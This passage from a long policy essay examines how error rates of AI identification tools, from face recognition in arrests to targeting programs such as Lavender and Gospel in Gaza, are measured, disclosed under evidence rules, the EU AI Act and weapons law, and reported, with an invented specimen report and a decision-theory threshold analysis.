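Better records are possible. In August 2026, Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) described a Pentagon report that accepted those deaths, which occurred in Yemen the year before. Such an admission supplies part of the ground truth, but to calculate a program's error rate, investigators would also need to know what the program had recommended and whether the people who died were its intended targets. The Pentagon's inquiry into the 2018 Somali strike found that personnel had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). If following procedure counts as success, an attack on the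 wrong people can be left out of the error count even when the military admits the deaths.

Identifying the dead would not settle every case either, because people disagree about who is a militant. Suppose investigators learn the names and jobs of 100 people whom an army killed as militants:

| Who they were | Number | Error if the target is any Hamas employee? | Error if the target is a fighter? |
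|---|---|---|---|
| Armed fighters | 60 | No | No |
| Police and civil defence workers employed by Hamas | 25 | No | Yes |
| People with no link to Hamas | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The share of wrong targets is 15% under the first definition and 40% under the second, even though the program and the people killed are the same. A tester has to choose the definition before counting wrong targets, and it should match the people whom the law allows the army to attack. Just Security warns that belonging to a suspect network is not enough by itself to make someone a lawful target.

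Adding face recognition does not solve this problem. The Post reports that soldiers compared photographs of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed the people were still active members. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy, points out that face recognition can establish who someone is but not whether he is a civilian. The decision to kill depends on whether he is a civilian, which a false positive rate for the face match does not measure.

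### Can AI reduce civilian harm?

Supporters of these systems argue that an army with better information will hit fewer wrong targets. Software can search years of satellite pictures for a buried rocket launcher, or use phone signals and drone video to estimate how many civilians are in an area. Anger also does not affect its output, and the senior officer who used Lavender told +972 that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

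The IDF told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, argued that finding enemy forces faster makes a war shorter and less deadly.

These arguments are plausible, and RUSI agrees that AI could improve targeting. But the supporters give no before-and-after error rates, and some of the reported evidence contradicts their claims. The Post describes an internal audit that found one Israeli language-processing program less accurate than a human officer would have been. +972 reports that software also miscounted the civilians in people's homes. RUSI concludes that the Israeli military used AI in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy.

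A system with a lower error rate can still make more errors if it proposes targets faster. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that the Gospel program then generated 100 a day. Suppose 10% of the analysts' targets were wrong, and 1% of the program's. The analysts would make 5 errors a year, and the program would make one a day.

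Whether that counts as more harm depends on what the army would otherwise have done. The program saves lives if the army would have bombed the same number of places with worse information, but it causes more deaths if the army would have run out of targets and stopped. The officers' accounts of pressure for more targets suggest that the second possibility is at least partly right for Gaza, but they don't show how many strikes would have gone ahead without the program.

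An army could test the narrower claim about accuracy on old cases. It could collect files on people whose role later became clear, for example from captured membership lists or the release of mistaken detainees, and remove the later information from the files. Analysts would then judge randomly chosen files with the program's help and the rest without it. The files would overrepresent people who survived or appeared in the enemy's records, so the error rates would not apply directly to new strikes. The test would at least show whether the program helps analysts tell fighters from civilians.

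## What do courts, laws and military rules require to be disclosed?

An army or police force that tested how often its AI identification system makes errors would seldom have to publish the result. Most rules that require information about errors apply when a company sells a product, a prosecutor takes a case to trial or an army adopts a new weapon, not when police make an arrest or an army carries out an airstrike.

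### Rule 702 and its note on error rates

Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert witness must persuade the judge that the expert is qualified and will help the jury, that the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data, and that it comes from a reliable method that was applied reliably. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judging a method, including whether anyone has tested it, its error rate and whether other scientists accept it.

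A 2023 amendment made explicit that it must be more likely than not that each requirement is met. That standard applies to the method rather than the match, so a judge who thinks a face recognition method is probably reliable could admit a match that is probably wrong because of a low base rate.

The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) reproduces the official note to the amendment for federal judges. The note says that a judge deciding whether to admit forensic testimony should receive "an estimate of the known or potential rate of error", based on studies of how often the method is accurate. But it qualifies the estimate with "where possible" and the studies with "where appropriate". It sets no maximum error rate, and a judge can admit a method without any estimate.

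Judges can also admit a method but limit what the expert says. In a 2019 firearms case in Washington, DC, the court let the examiner say only that the gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge case. This limit avoids overclaiming, but a jury still can't tell how many other guns also could not be excluded.

Bitemark evidence shows what can happen when courts rely on earlier rulings instead of error rates. By 1992, courts in 35 states had accepted it. Some took "judicial notice" of its reliability, meaning they considered it too well established to need proof. The first state supreme court to do so, in West Virginia, relied on the Wisconsin case of Robert Lee Stinson, whom DNA evidence cleared in 2009.

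### The proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 does not clearly apply if nobody testifies as an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who presents a face recognition result but merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The defence can cross-examine that witness but will learn nothing about the software's errors.

To address this, the committee proposed a new Rule 707. Under the wording that Law360 reported in 2025, if "machine-generated evidence" was offered without an expert, and Rule 702 would have applied to a human witness giving the same evidence, a judge could admit it only if it met Rule 702's standards. The draft exempted basic scientific instruments. Public comment opened in August 2025, and the committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee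 on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026).

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. WLF (2026), a pro-business legal foundation, pointed out that the term would literally cover a computer printout. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. That seems better because it distinguishes a program that identifies a suspect from one that prints a bank statement.

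Some commenters said there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others feared that the rule would encourage the practice. Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this" (Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). That answer is convincing on the law, but a rule that describes how to manage without an expert might still lead more lawyers to try.

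The hardest dispute was over whether AI output should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it. Supporters of requiring an expert wanted someone the other side could question. Opponents said unbiased validation tests could show that a system is reliable. As a compromise, the committee's revised draft normally requires an expert but lets a judge accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances". It also requires advance notice to the other side and replaces "machine-generated" with a definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 law.

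A note to the revised draft lists what judges would usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances;
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether they and the other side have access to it;
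- whether the other side has received enough information about how it works.

This list is close to PCAST's criteria and would be a real improvement. Under the note, validation studies with "a low rate of error" could make up for a program that nobody can explain. But the note doesn't specify how low the rate must be, or whether it should be an FPIR, a false match rate or the share of matches that are wrong. The draft also exempts facts of which a court may take judicial notice. The note applies this exemption to an AI system's reliability, which looks risky after the bitemark cases.

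On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to consult technical and legal experts before sending the revised draft out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the committee planned an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November officials were moving slowly toward shelving the wider AI project.

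The same project includes a draft rule on deepfakes, which is relevant because a program can correctly match a suspect's voice to a recording that somebody faked. Under the draft, as described in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), the person challenging the recording would first have to produce evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the recording is more likely than not authentic. The committee has little data on how often this comes up. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, 15 had seen a party challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake.

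### Matches that the jury never hears about

Even a finished Rule 707 would not have covered most of the known wrongful arrests, because police still use face recognition matches mainly as leads rather than as trial evidence. The judges' manual says that face recognition "cannot yet" match two photographs for use as identification evidence at trial because of its limited accuracy. It cites a 2015 New York decision that said face recognition can aid an investigation but is not reliable enough for a jury. The software has improved greatly since then, so the concern about accuracy may be out of date for good photographs.

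A lead from an AI identification system can put someone in jail without becoming trial evidence. The prosecutor can present a witness who picked out the suspect and leave out the AI search, so the judge has no search result to assess under Rule 702. Apart from those on privilege, the Federal Rules of Evidence also do not apply to arrest warrants, bail or extradition (Rule 1101). Most American defendants plead guilty and never have a trial.

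A match that is too unreliable to present to a jury may avoid a reliability hearing for that reason, even though it led to the arrest. The ruling that let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a Kentucky detective addresses part of this gap, but it applies only after the arrest and does not require disclosure of an error rate.

### Arteaga's request for the error rate

Defendants can try to get the information through discovery, in which each side obtains evidence from the other before trial. Francisco Arteaga, whom New Jersey police charged with robbery after a face search, asked for the software's name, manufacturer, source code and error rates. According to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), his lawyer also wanted the analyst's qualifications, details of the mugshot database and any changes the analyst had made to the surveillance stills.

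The trial judge refused to order disclosure in May 2022. In June 2023 an appeals court reversed that decision and told the judge to order the disclosure. Judge Mawla (2023) wrote for the court that face recognition was so new that nobody could tell whether the material would help the defence without seeing it. He added that the "Defendant must have the tools to impeach the State's case and sow reasonable doubt," according to the New Jersey State Bar Foundation.

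The defence needs both of the requested items, the error rate and the details of any image editing, because an error rate for clean mugshots would mean little if the analyst had edited a blurred still. Biometric Update's *Fight over disclosure of FRT used by NJ cops* reports that the ruling also covers how the software performed in NIST's tests.

But the dispute over disclosure took almost 13 months from the refusal to the reversal, and a judge had sent Arteaga to jail until his trial. Prosecutors also can't disclose an error rate that nobody has measured. If nobody has tested the software under casework conditions, the most useful disclosure is to say so.

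New Jersey's highest court has since considered the same question of how much the defence may see, in *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026), a murder case. Its unanimous decision of 24 June 2026 takes precedence over Arteaga in the state. The search in Miles's case was different. An informant watched surveillance footage and recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy". Police searched with pictures from a social media account, and the software returned Miles's mugshot, which the informant then identified as the same man. According to the defence's *Respondent's Supplemental Brief*, three other people identified Miles in a shop video recorded about 90 minutes before the shooting.

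An informant who already knows someone is a better check on a face match than a stranger choosing from a lineup. The error rate would still help in judging whether the account and the mugshot belonged to the same man, but not whether he fired the gun.

### The EU's declared accuracy

The EU's AI Act classes remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database with a CCTV still, as high-risk. Articles 13 and 15 require the company that supplies such a system to state its accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. The instructions must also describe known circumstances that affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs on particular groups.

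The Act is one of the few laws that require a declared accuracy figure before anyone uses a system. However, it sets no minimum accuracy for face searches, and the declared figure may come from good-quality portraits.

Article 26 covers searches made after the event. Police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person need authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest. They do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. This may exempt many searches like those that led to the American arrests. Police must record each use and report yearly to regulators. They may not make a decision that harms someone legally based only on the system's output.

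Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt police on the grounds that this is disproportionate.

As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 and gave public authorities until 2030 to make many older systems comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main date for biometric systems to December 2027 at the latest, so a police force should check the amended timetable before relying on the 2026 date. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

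### British courts and police

The UK has no equivalent law on declared accuracy. Under the Criminal Practice Directions in England and Wales, judges should consider whether an expert has taken proper account of a method's margin of uncertainty. After a charge, prosecutors there must disclose material that could reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. That could well include a known high error rate, but neither rule requires police to measure error rates. The Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code, in force since October 2023, requires validation for the forensic activities it covers.

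In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled on a challenge by Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition cameras. It held that the force had breached its equality duty, partly because it had never checked, directly or through independent testing, whether the software was unacceptably biased by race or sex. The manufacturer's wish to keep its training data secret did not excuse the force.

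Under that ruling, a public body's legal duty includes testing a system before using it, which is more useful to an innocent passer-by than disclosure before trial. The ruling does not set an acceptable error rate or an acceptable difference between groups. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework for police face recognition, including stronger oversight. Requiring forces to publish error rates at the threshold they use would be an obvious addition.

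### What the ISO standards add

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary standards that laws and contracts can make binding. ISO/IEC 19795-1, on biometric testing, defines measures such as FPIR and FNIR and explains how to report them. A companion standard from 2024, ISO/IEC 19795-10, covers differences in performance between demographic groups.

The 2006 edition of the main standard also gives the "rule of 30" for judging the size of a test. If a test produces 30 independent errors, the true error rate is within about 30% of the measured one, with 90% confidence. The reason is that a count of about 30 random errors has a standard deviation of √30, or 5.5, and 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations:

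1.645 × 5.5 ≈ 9, which is 30% of 30

To measure an FPIR of about 1 in 1,000 this precisely, a tester needs about 30,000 searches for people outside the gallery. Under the 3/n rule, about 3,000 such searches with no errors are enough to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

ISO 21043 covers forensic work from the crime scene to the report, and its parts on interpretation and reporting appeared in 2025. It supports likelihood ratios but also allows examiners to express the strength of evidence in words. A laboratory could therefore follow the reporting standard without giving a number, whereas ISO/IEC 19795-1 requires biometric testers to give one.

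### Doubt about who is a civilian

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for places normally used by civilians, such as homes and schools, and Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets.

The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but since July 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has said that commanders must presume people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Britain has joined the protocol but declared that the presumption applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment.

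None of these texts specifies how much doubt is too much. If 10% of the people on a program's list are wrongly included, lawyers could disagree on whether that error rate alone creates enough doubt to forbid an attack on someone listed. There is good reason not to set a percentage, because armies might treat a 90% accuracy requirement as permission to be wrong one time in ten. But even without a numerical limit, a commander who does not know the error rate cannot judge how much doubt there is, so the duty to verify could reasonably include asking for that rate.

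### Reviewing and testing weapons

Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would break international law in some or all circumstances. States do not have to publish these reviews, and the article does not mention error rates. Without test results, a reviewer can hardly tell whether a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians, but the public may never see those results. It is unclear whether software that only suggests targets counts as a means of warfare. States that say it does not can avoid reviewing such software, even if they use its output to decide whom to attack.

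The US rules on testing are more specific. The January 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. If a weapon's behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning, the military must test it again. Realistic testing should have caught a program that failed when a sensor was at a new angle.

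U.S. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no maximum error rate and does not require the Pentagon to publish what it measures. It may not cover a separate program that gives analysts a list of names.

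Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons in time for a conference in November 2026. The drafts the group discussed in 2025 dealt with human control, legal review and testing but contained no numerical error rate. A treaty based closely on them would have left each state to decide how accurate its systems must be.

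### Which rules require a number?

| Rule | Who gets the information | When | Numerical error rate required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Rule 702 | Judge and the other side | Before expert evidence reaches a jury | No; the note recommends an estimate where possible |
| Revised draft of Rule 707 | Judge and the other side | Before AI evidence reaches a jury | No; not in force |
| New Jersey's Arteaga ruling | Defence | After the charge | Yes, if one exists; see Miles for current law |
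| EU AI Act | Police or other user | When the supplier provides the system | Yes, as declared accuracy, but with no set minimum |
| English practice directions | Judge | Before expert evidence reaches a jury | No |
| ISO/IEC 19795-1 | Readers of the test report | After a test | Yes, but the standard is voluntary |
| ISO 21043 | Readers of the forensic report | After an examination | No |
| Doubt rule, Article 50 | Nobody in particular | Before an attack | No |
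| Weapons review, Article 36 | The state itself | Before a new weapon is adopted | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon officials | Before development and use | No |

None of these rules requires an officer about to make an arrest, or a commander about to order an attack, to see an error rate measured in similar conditions. The EU's rule comes closest, because the police force gets the supplier's figure in advance. But that figure can stay in the instruction manual, and the officer may see only a name and a score before acting.

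## What should an error report contain before someone is jailed or attacked?

An officer who sees only a name and a score needs a page or two explaining how the program's test results apply to the case. Several reporting formats cover part of this, although they were not designed for arrests or airstrikes.

### Existing formats

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a short "model card" with every trained AI model. The card gives the model's version, its intended uses, and the decision threshold and the reason for choosing it. It also breaks down error rates by group of people, type of camera and conditions such as lighting, with confidence intervals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing the share of positive results that are wrong as well as the false positive and false negative rates. They point out that people who run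 a surveillance system may care most about false negatives, while the people it watches may care more about false positives.

A model card describes a program in general, not the image in a particular case. It also depends on the honesty and effort of whoever fills it in. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, as of October 2022. About 74% had a section on training, but only 15% had one on evaluation and 17% one on limitations. Even among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, fewer than half had either section. Few of these models were police tools, and documentation may have improved since, but a voluntary format did not get most developers to report errors.

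Forensic guidelines start from the case. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which applies in England and Wales, tells experts to state the two explanations they compared, the data they used and any validation results. It prefers a numerical likelihood ratio and matches the precision to the evidence:

- With good, relevant data, the expert gives one or two significant figures.
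- With limited data, the expert gives an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred".
- With only personal experience, the expert uses words and says that other experts may disagree.

The guidance also separates questions about the source of a trace from questions about what someone did. That distinction would have helped in Angela Lipps's case, because even a correct match would not have shown who was in the bank.

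However, the guidance does not require a likelihood ratio for "investigative" opinions, which suggest possible explanations without measuring their strength. A face search that produces a lead probably falls into this category. The exemption should end once police use the lead to justify an arrest, because they then need to know how strong it is.

NIST's *New Report* page summarises February 2026 guidance on the statistics of AI tests. The guidance distinguishes a program's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a face program makes 10 errors in 1,000 test searches. If it makes the same 10 errors every time, its error rate on that test is exactly 1%. Every police search is new, and for new searches of the same kind as the test, the rate could be as high as 1.7%. According to the guidance, testers should state which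 of the two accuracies they are reporting and what they have assumed.

NIST's examples are language models answering exam-style questions, but the distinction applies equally to photographs. According to ExecutiveGov, a related draft, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the test covered. An officer could not learn from either document how likely a particular match is to be wrong.

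### A specimen report

This invented example combines the three approaches. A man has robbed a pharmacy, and police have searched their custody photographs for a match to a blurred still from the pharmacy's camera.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | One candidate, with a similarity score of 0.66 |
| Software | Version 4.2, the same version and settings as in the test |
| Threshold | 0.62; the software returns only the top candidate above it |
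| Gallery | 50,000 custody photographs, including 10,000 of men from the candidate's ethnic group |
| Probe | Original frame, 35 pixels between the eyes, face turned 20 degrees |
| Test material | Stills of 350 volunteers from similar cameras, searched against the same gallery |
| Differences from the case | The volunteers did not try to hide their faces; the candidate's photograph is nine years old, and few in the test were older than five |
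| Likelihood ratio | About 100,000, if the alternative is another man from the same group |
| Human step | One examiner agreed with the match after seeing the score; in a test, examiners accepted 32 of the software's 40 false matches and 38 of 40 correct ones |
| Unknown | Whether the robber is in the gallery; the error rate for brothers and other close relatives; the effect of such an old photograph |

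The report should also give the counts behind the error rates. For people who were not in the gallery, the test produced these results:

| Test images | Searches | False matches | FPIR | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp stills, everyone | 1,500 | 3 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Blurred stills, everyone | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Blurred stills, men from the candidate's group | 200 | 8 | 4.0% | 7.1% |

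Among people who were in the gallery, the software missed 5 of 500 from sharp stills and 60 of 200 from blurred ones. It therefore finds about 70% of people in the gallery from blurred stills, and the rate was the same for the candidate's group.

The likelihood ratio comes from the last row of the table. If the robber is another man from the candidate's group, the software returns a stranger in up to 7.1% of searches. Assuming this stranger is always one of the 10,000 men in the group, an average innocent man among them has a 1 in 141,000 chance of being returned. If the candidate is the robber, the software has a 70% chance of returning him. Dividing 0.7 by 1/141,000 gives about 99,000, which the report rounds to 100,000.

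The same calculation with the figures for everyone gives a ratio of about 1.1 million. A report without results for the candidate's group would therefore overstate the evidence against him by a factor of 11.

The ratio of 100,000 is so large because each search compares the probe with 10,000 men from the group and rarely returns any of them. It may still seem too high for a blurred picture, since the Forensic Science Regulator considers even 1,000 unlikely from one observation without relevant, high-quality data. The ratio is also an average, so a man with a common type of face would have a lower one. The upper bound treats the 200 searches as independent, although they might come from only 80 volunteers.

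Examiners accepted 95% of correct matches and 80% of false ones, so an examiner's agreement adds almost no evidence that a match is correct (a likelihood ratio of about 1.2). The report therefore leaves it out of the calculation.

Finally, the report shows how often such a match would be wrong, depending on how many other men could equally well have been the robber before the search:

| Other men who could be the robber | Chance that the match is wrong |
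|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 91% |

If the test had included no images of the same kind as the still, the report would have to replace the likelihood ratio and this whole table with "unknown".

A report on a proposed military target should also define what counts as a fighter, and say who decided the right answers in the test and from what evidence. It should give the date someone last checked where the person was or what the building was used for.

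### How sure is sure enough?

The specimen gives a probability, but someone still has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. A simple rule from decision theory compares the expected harm from each possible mistake. Let p be the probability that the identification is correct, C1 the harm from acting against the wrong person, and C2 the harm from holding back when the identification was right.

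- Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1.
- Holding back has an expected cost of p × C2.

Acting is better when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2. Rearranging gives

p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If acting against the wrong person is as bad as failing to act against the right one, the probability p that the identification is correct has to exceed 50%. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that makes punishing an innocent person ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, so p has to exceed 10/11, or about 91%. If acting against the wrong person is 100 times as bad, p has to exceed 100/101, or about 99%.

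Under the rule, the posterior odds must exceed C1 ÷ C2 to justify an arrest. If the prior odds are 1 to 100,000 and C1 ÷ C2 is 100, the likelihood ratio must exceed 100 × 100,000, or ten million. The specimen's ratio is 100,000, which is too low by a factor of 100. Police would also need independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100, such as phone records placing the candidate near the pharmacy.

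US law requires much less for an arrest. Probable cause is enough, and courts refuse to express it as a percentage, though it can be less than 50%. Lipps spent more than five months in jail before anyone cleared her, which weakens the argument that C1 is smaller for an arrest because a short arrest does less harm than a long sentence.

The harm from holding back also depends on what else police could do. If the suspect isn't about to flee or hurt anyone, holding back may only mean waiting a day to check an alibi. C2 is then small, so the required probability rises. Delaying Lipps's arrest to check her bank records would have done very little harm.

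For an attack, the rule needs another term, because even a strike on the right person may kill bystanders. If B is the expected harm to bystanders whether or not the identification is right, acting is better only when

p > (C1 + B) ÷ (C1 + C2)

When B is as large as C2, the right-hand side reaches 100%, so no identification is certain enough to justify the strike, however accurate the recognition program is.

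### Should rights depend on costs?

Many people would reject this calculation because it lets a large enough benefit to others outweigh anyone's freedom or life. Suppose police fear that a bomber will kill hundreds of people and set C2 at 100 times C1. The required probability falls to about 1%, so the rule would allow them to lock up 100 people to catch one bomber, knowing that the other 99 were innocent. An army could use the same reasoning to kill someone who was almost certainly a civilian.

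A defender of the rule can reply that every justice system accepts some mistakes. Any police force that makes arrests will sometimes arrest innocent people, whether or not anyone states an acceptable error rate.

That is true, but detaining someone who is probably innocent is different from accepting occasional mistakes about people who are probably guilty, so the objection seems right as a limit on the rule. The law could set a minimum probability that no benefit to others can lower, and use the cost calculation only to raise it. The people who want to act should not set the costs, because an officer or commander can justify almost any decision by choosing a large enough C2.

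### Can people understand the numbers?

A correct report doesn't help a reader who misunderstands it. Researchers can test understanding by asking people for their odds that an identification is correct before and after they hear the evidence, then dividing the second odds by the first. Someone who hears a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and moves from odds of 1:10 to 5:1 has treated the ratio as if it were 50.

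In *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 papers and concluded that research has not yet shown which format works best. People usually gave more weight to stronger evidence, but they may have done so only when the two ratios fell on either side of a threshold somewhere between 100 and 450. In an experiment described in NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, mock jurors judged ratios of 450 and 495,000 to be similarly incriminating. If the prior odds that the suspect is the right person are 1 to 100,000, a ratio of 450 leaves a 99.6% chance that the suspect is the wrong person, while a ratio of 495,000 leaves about a 17% chance.

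Describing the strength of evidence in words causes other problems. In the same research, by the psychologist Kristy Martire, over half the participants thought a defendant was less likely to be guilty after hearing evidence against him described as "weak or limited", even though weak evidence of guilt should slightly raise the probability.

Verbal scales also differ. On the regulator's scale, evidence is "much more probable" under one explanation if the likelihood ratio is between 100 and 1,000. On a scale that Morrison and colleagues adapted from European guidelines, the same phrase means 1,000 to 10,000. A reader who knows only one scale could misjudge the strength of evidence reported on the other by a factor of ten.

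People's beliefs about a method may also affect how they interpret its statistics. Thompson and Newman tested the same statistics with different types of evidence in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics* (2015). According to the 2025 review, participants gave a ratio more weight for DNA than for shoe prints. For shoe prints, they did not distinguish between ratios of 100 and a million. Officers who think AI is either infallible or worthless might similarly ignore the number in a face recognition report.

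Explaining what a likelihood ratio means does not solve the problem. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed people videos of expert testimony, some of which included an explanation. Slightly more of the people who heard the explanation used the ratio correctly, but no fewer gave answers consistent with the prosecutor's fallacy.

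The studies in the review tested students, members of the public, jurors and some criminal justice professionals, but not military commanders. They mostly asked people to judge guilt from written evidence, without the time pressure of an arrest or attack. A report should therefore do the multiplication for the reader and give the result as a count, such as "of 100 matches like this one, about 50 would name the wrong man". This seems easier to understand than a likelihood ratio, but it still needs testing. A police force could give officers reports on closed cases with known answers, vary the wording at random and see which version leads to the fewest wrong decisions to arrest.

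### Practical objections

Companies and armies often want to keep their systems secret. They can report a count of errors without revealing source code or training methods, and Mitchell and colleagues did not ask developers to publish proprietary techniques. Under the regulator's guidance, experts may use unpublished data, but the other side's expert should be able to inspect it if the result is in dispute. Armies have a better reason for secrecy, since an enemy who learned that a program fails from a certain angle could exploit the weakness. They could still show the results to the commander and to auditors with security clearance.

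Cost is a more serious problem for a small police force. Writing a detailed model card took about 40 minutes in Liang and colleagues' study. Running the tests takes far longer. A laboratory can save money by testing a system in advance under common conditions and reusing the results, as the voice-comparison consensus by Morrison and colleagues allows. A test that cost $500,000 and covered 10,000 searches would add $50 to the cost of each search. The whole test would cost a twentieth of the $10 million that Lipps is suing for.

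Some police forces will not have enough suitable pictures. They could share volunteers and test images, or use artificial images that testers have checked against real ones. If they still have no suitable data, they should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the match.

Software updates can make a report out of date within weeks. Mitchell and colleagues describe a program that rates how offensive a comment is. Its first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while its fifth was much fairer, so a report on either version would mislead users of the other. Police can refuse to install an update until it has passed the same test as the old version. The software can run most of that test unattended. In a March 2026 publication, NIST researchers noted a growing need to monitor AI systems after deployment. Such monitoring could reveal changes that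 a vendor did not announce.

A general error rate can help an officer judge a single match, even though that match is either right or wrong. An officer who trusts a match without an error rate is also relying on past cases, but hasn't counted them. A stronger objection to using a general rate is that it may come from cases unlike this one. For this reason, the specimen uses a rate measured on blurred stills and men from the candidate's group, which changed the FPIR from 0.2% to 4%. Each narrower category leaves fewer test searches and widens the uncertainty, so the report cannot narrow the category to this case alone.

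The estimated chance that a match is wrong should also reflect facts that the test did not cover. If the candidate was in hospital during the robbery, the match is wrong, however low the error rate. If nothing distinguishes the match from those in the test, the measured error rate is the best available estimate.

### Uses to ban outright

Some critics would ban certain uses regardless of the reported error rate. The EU's AI Act already prohibits building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV. A lower error rate would not make such a database legal, because the harm includes making everyone searchable. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it objects to leaving life-and-death decisions to machines.

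Opponents of bans reply that bans can cause deaths. Face recognition can find a kidnapped child, and a weapon that distinguishes soldiers from civilians better than a frightened recruit might kill fewer civilians. Error rates are relevant to that argument, but they are not enough to decide whether a society should accept permanent surveillance or killing without a human decision.

Critics also worry that a report's precise numbers could make a bad practice look respectable. That could happen, especially if officers treat the report as permission to act. Publishing the minimum probability required to act in advance, and recording every decision to act below it, would make this misuse easier to detect.

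The case for a ban is strongest when nobody can check whether the identifications were correct. If an army labels people as militants from their phone use and cannot establish afterwards who they were, it cannot measure its error rate. It should not kill people based on those labels, even if it thinks the program is probably accurate.
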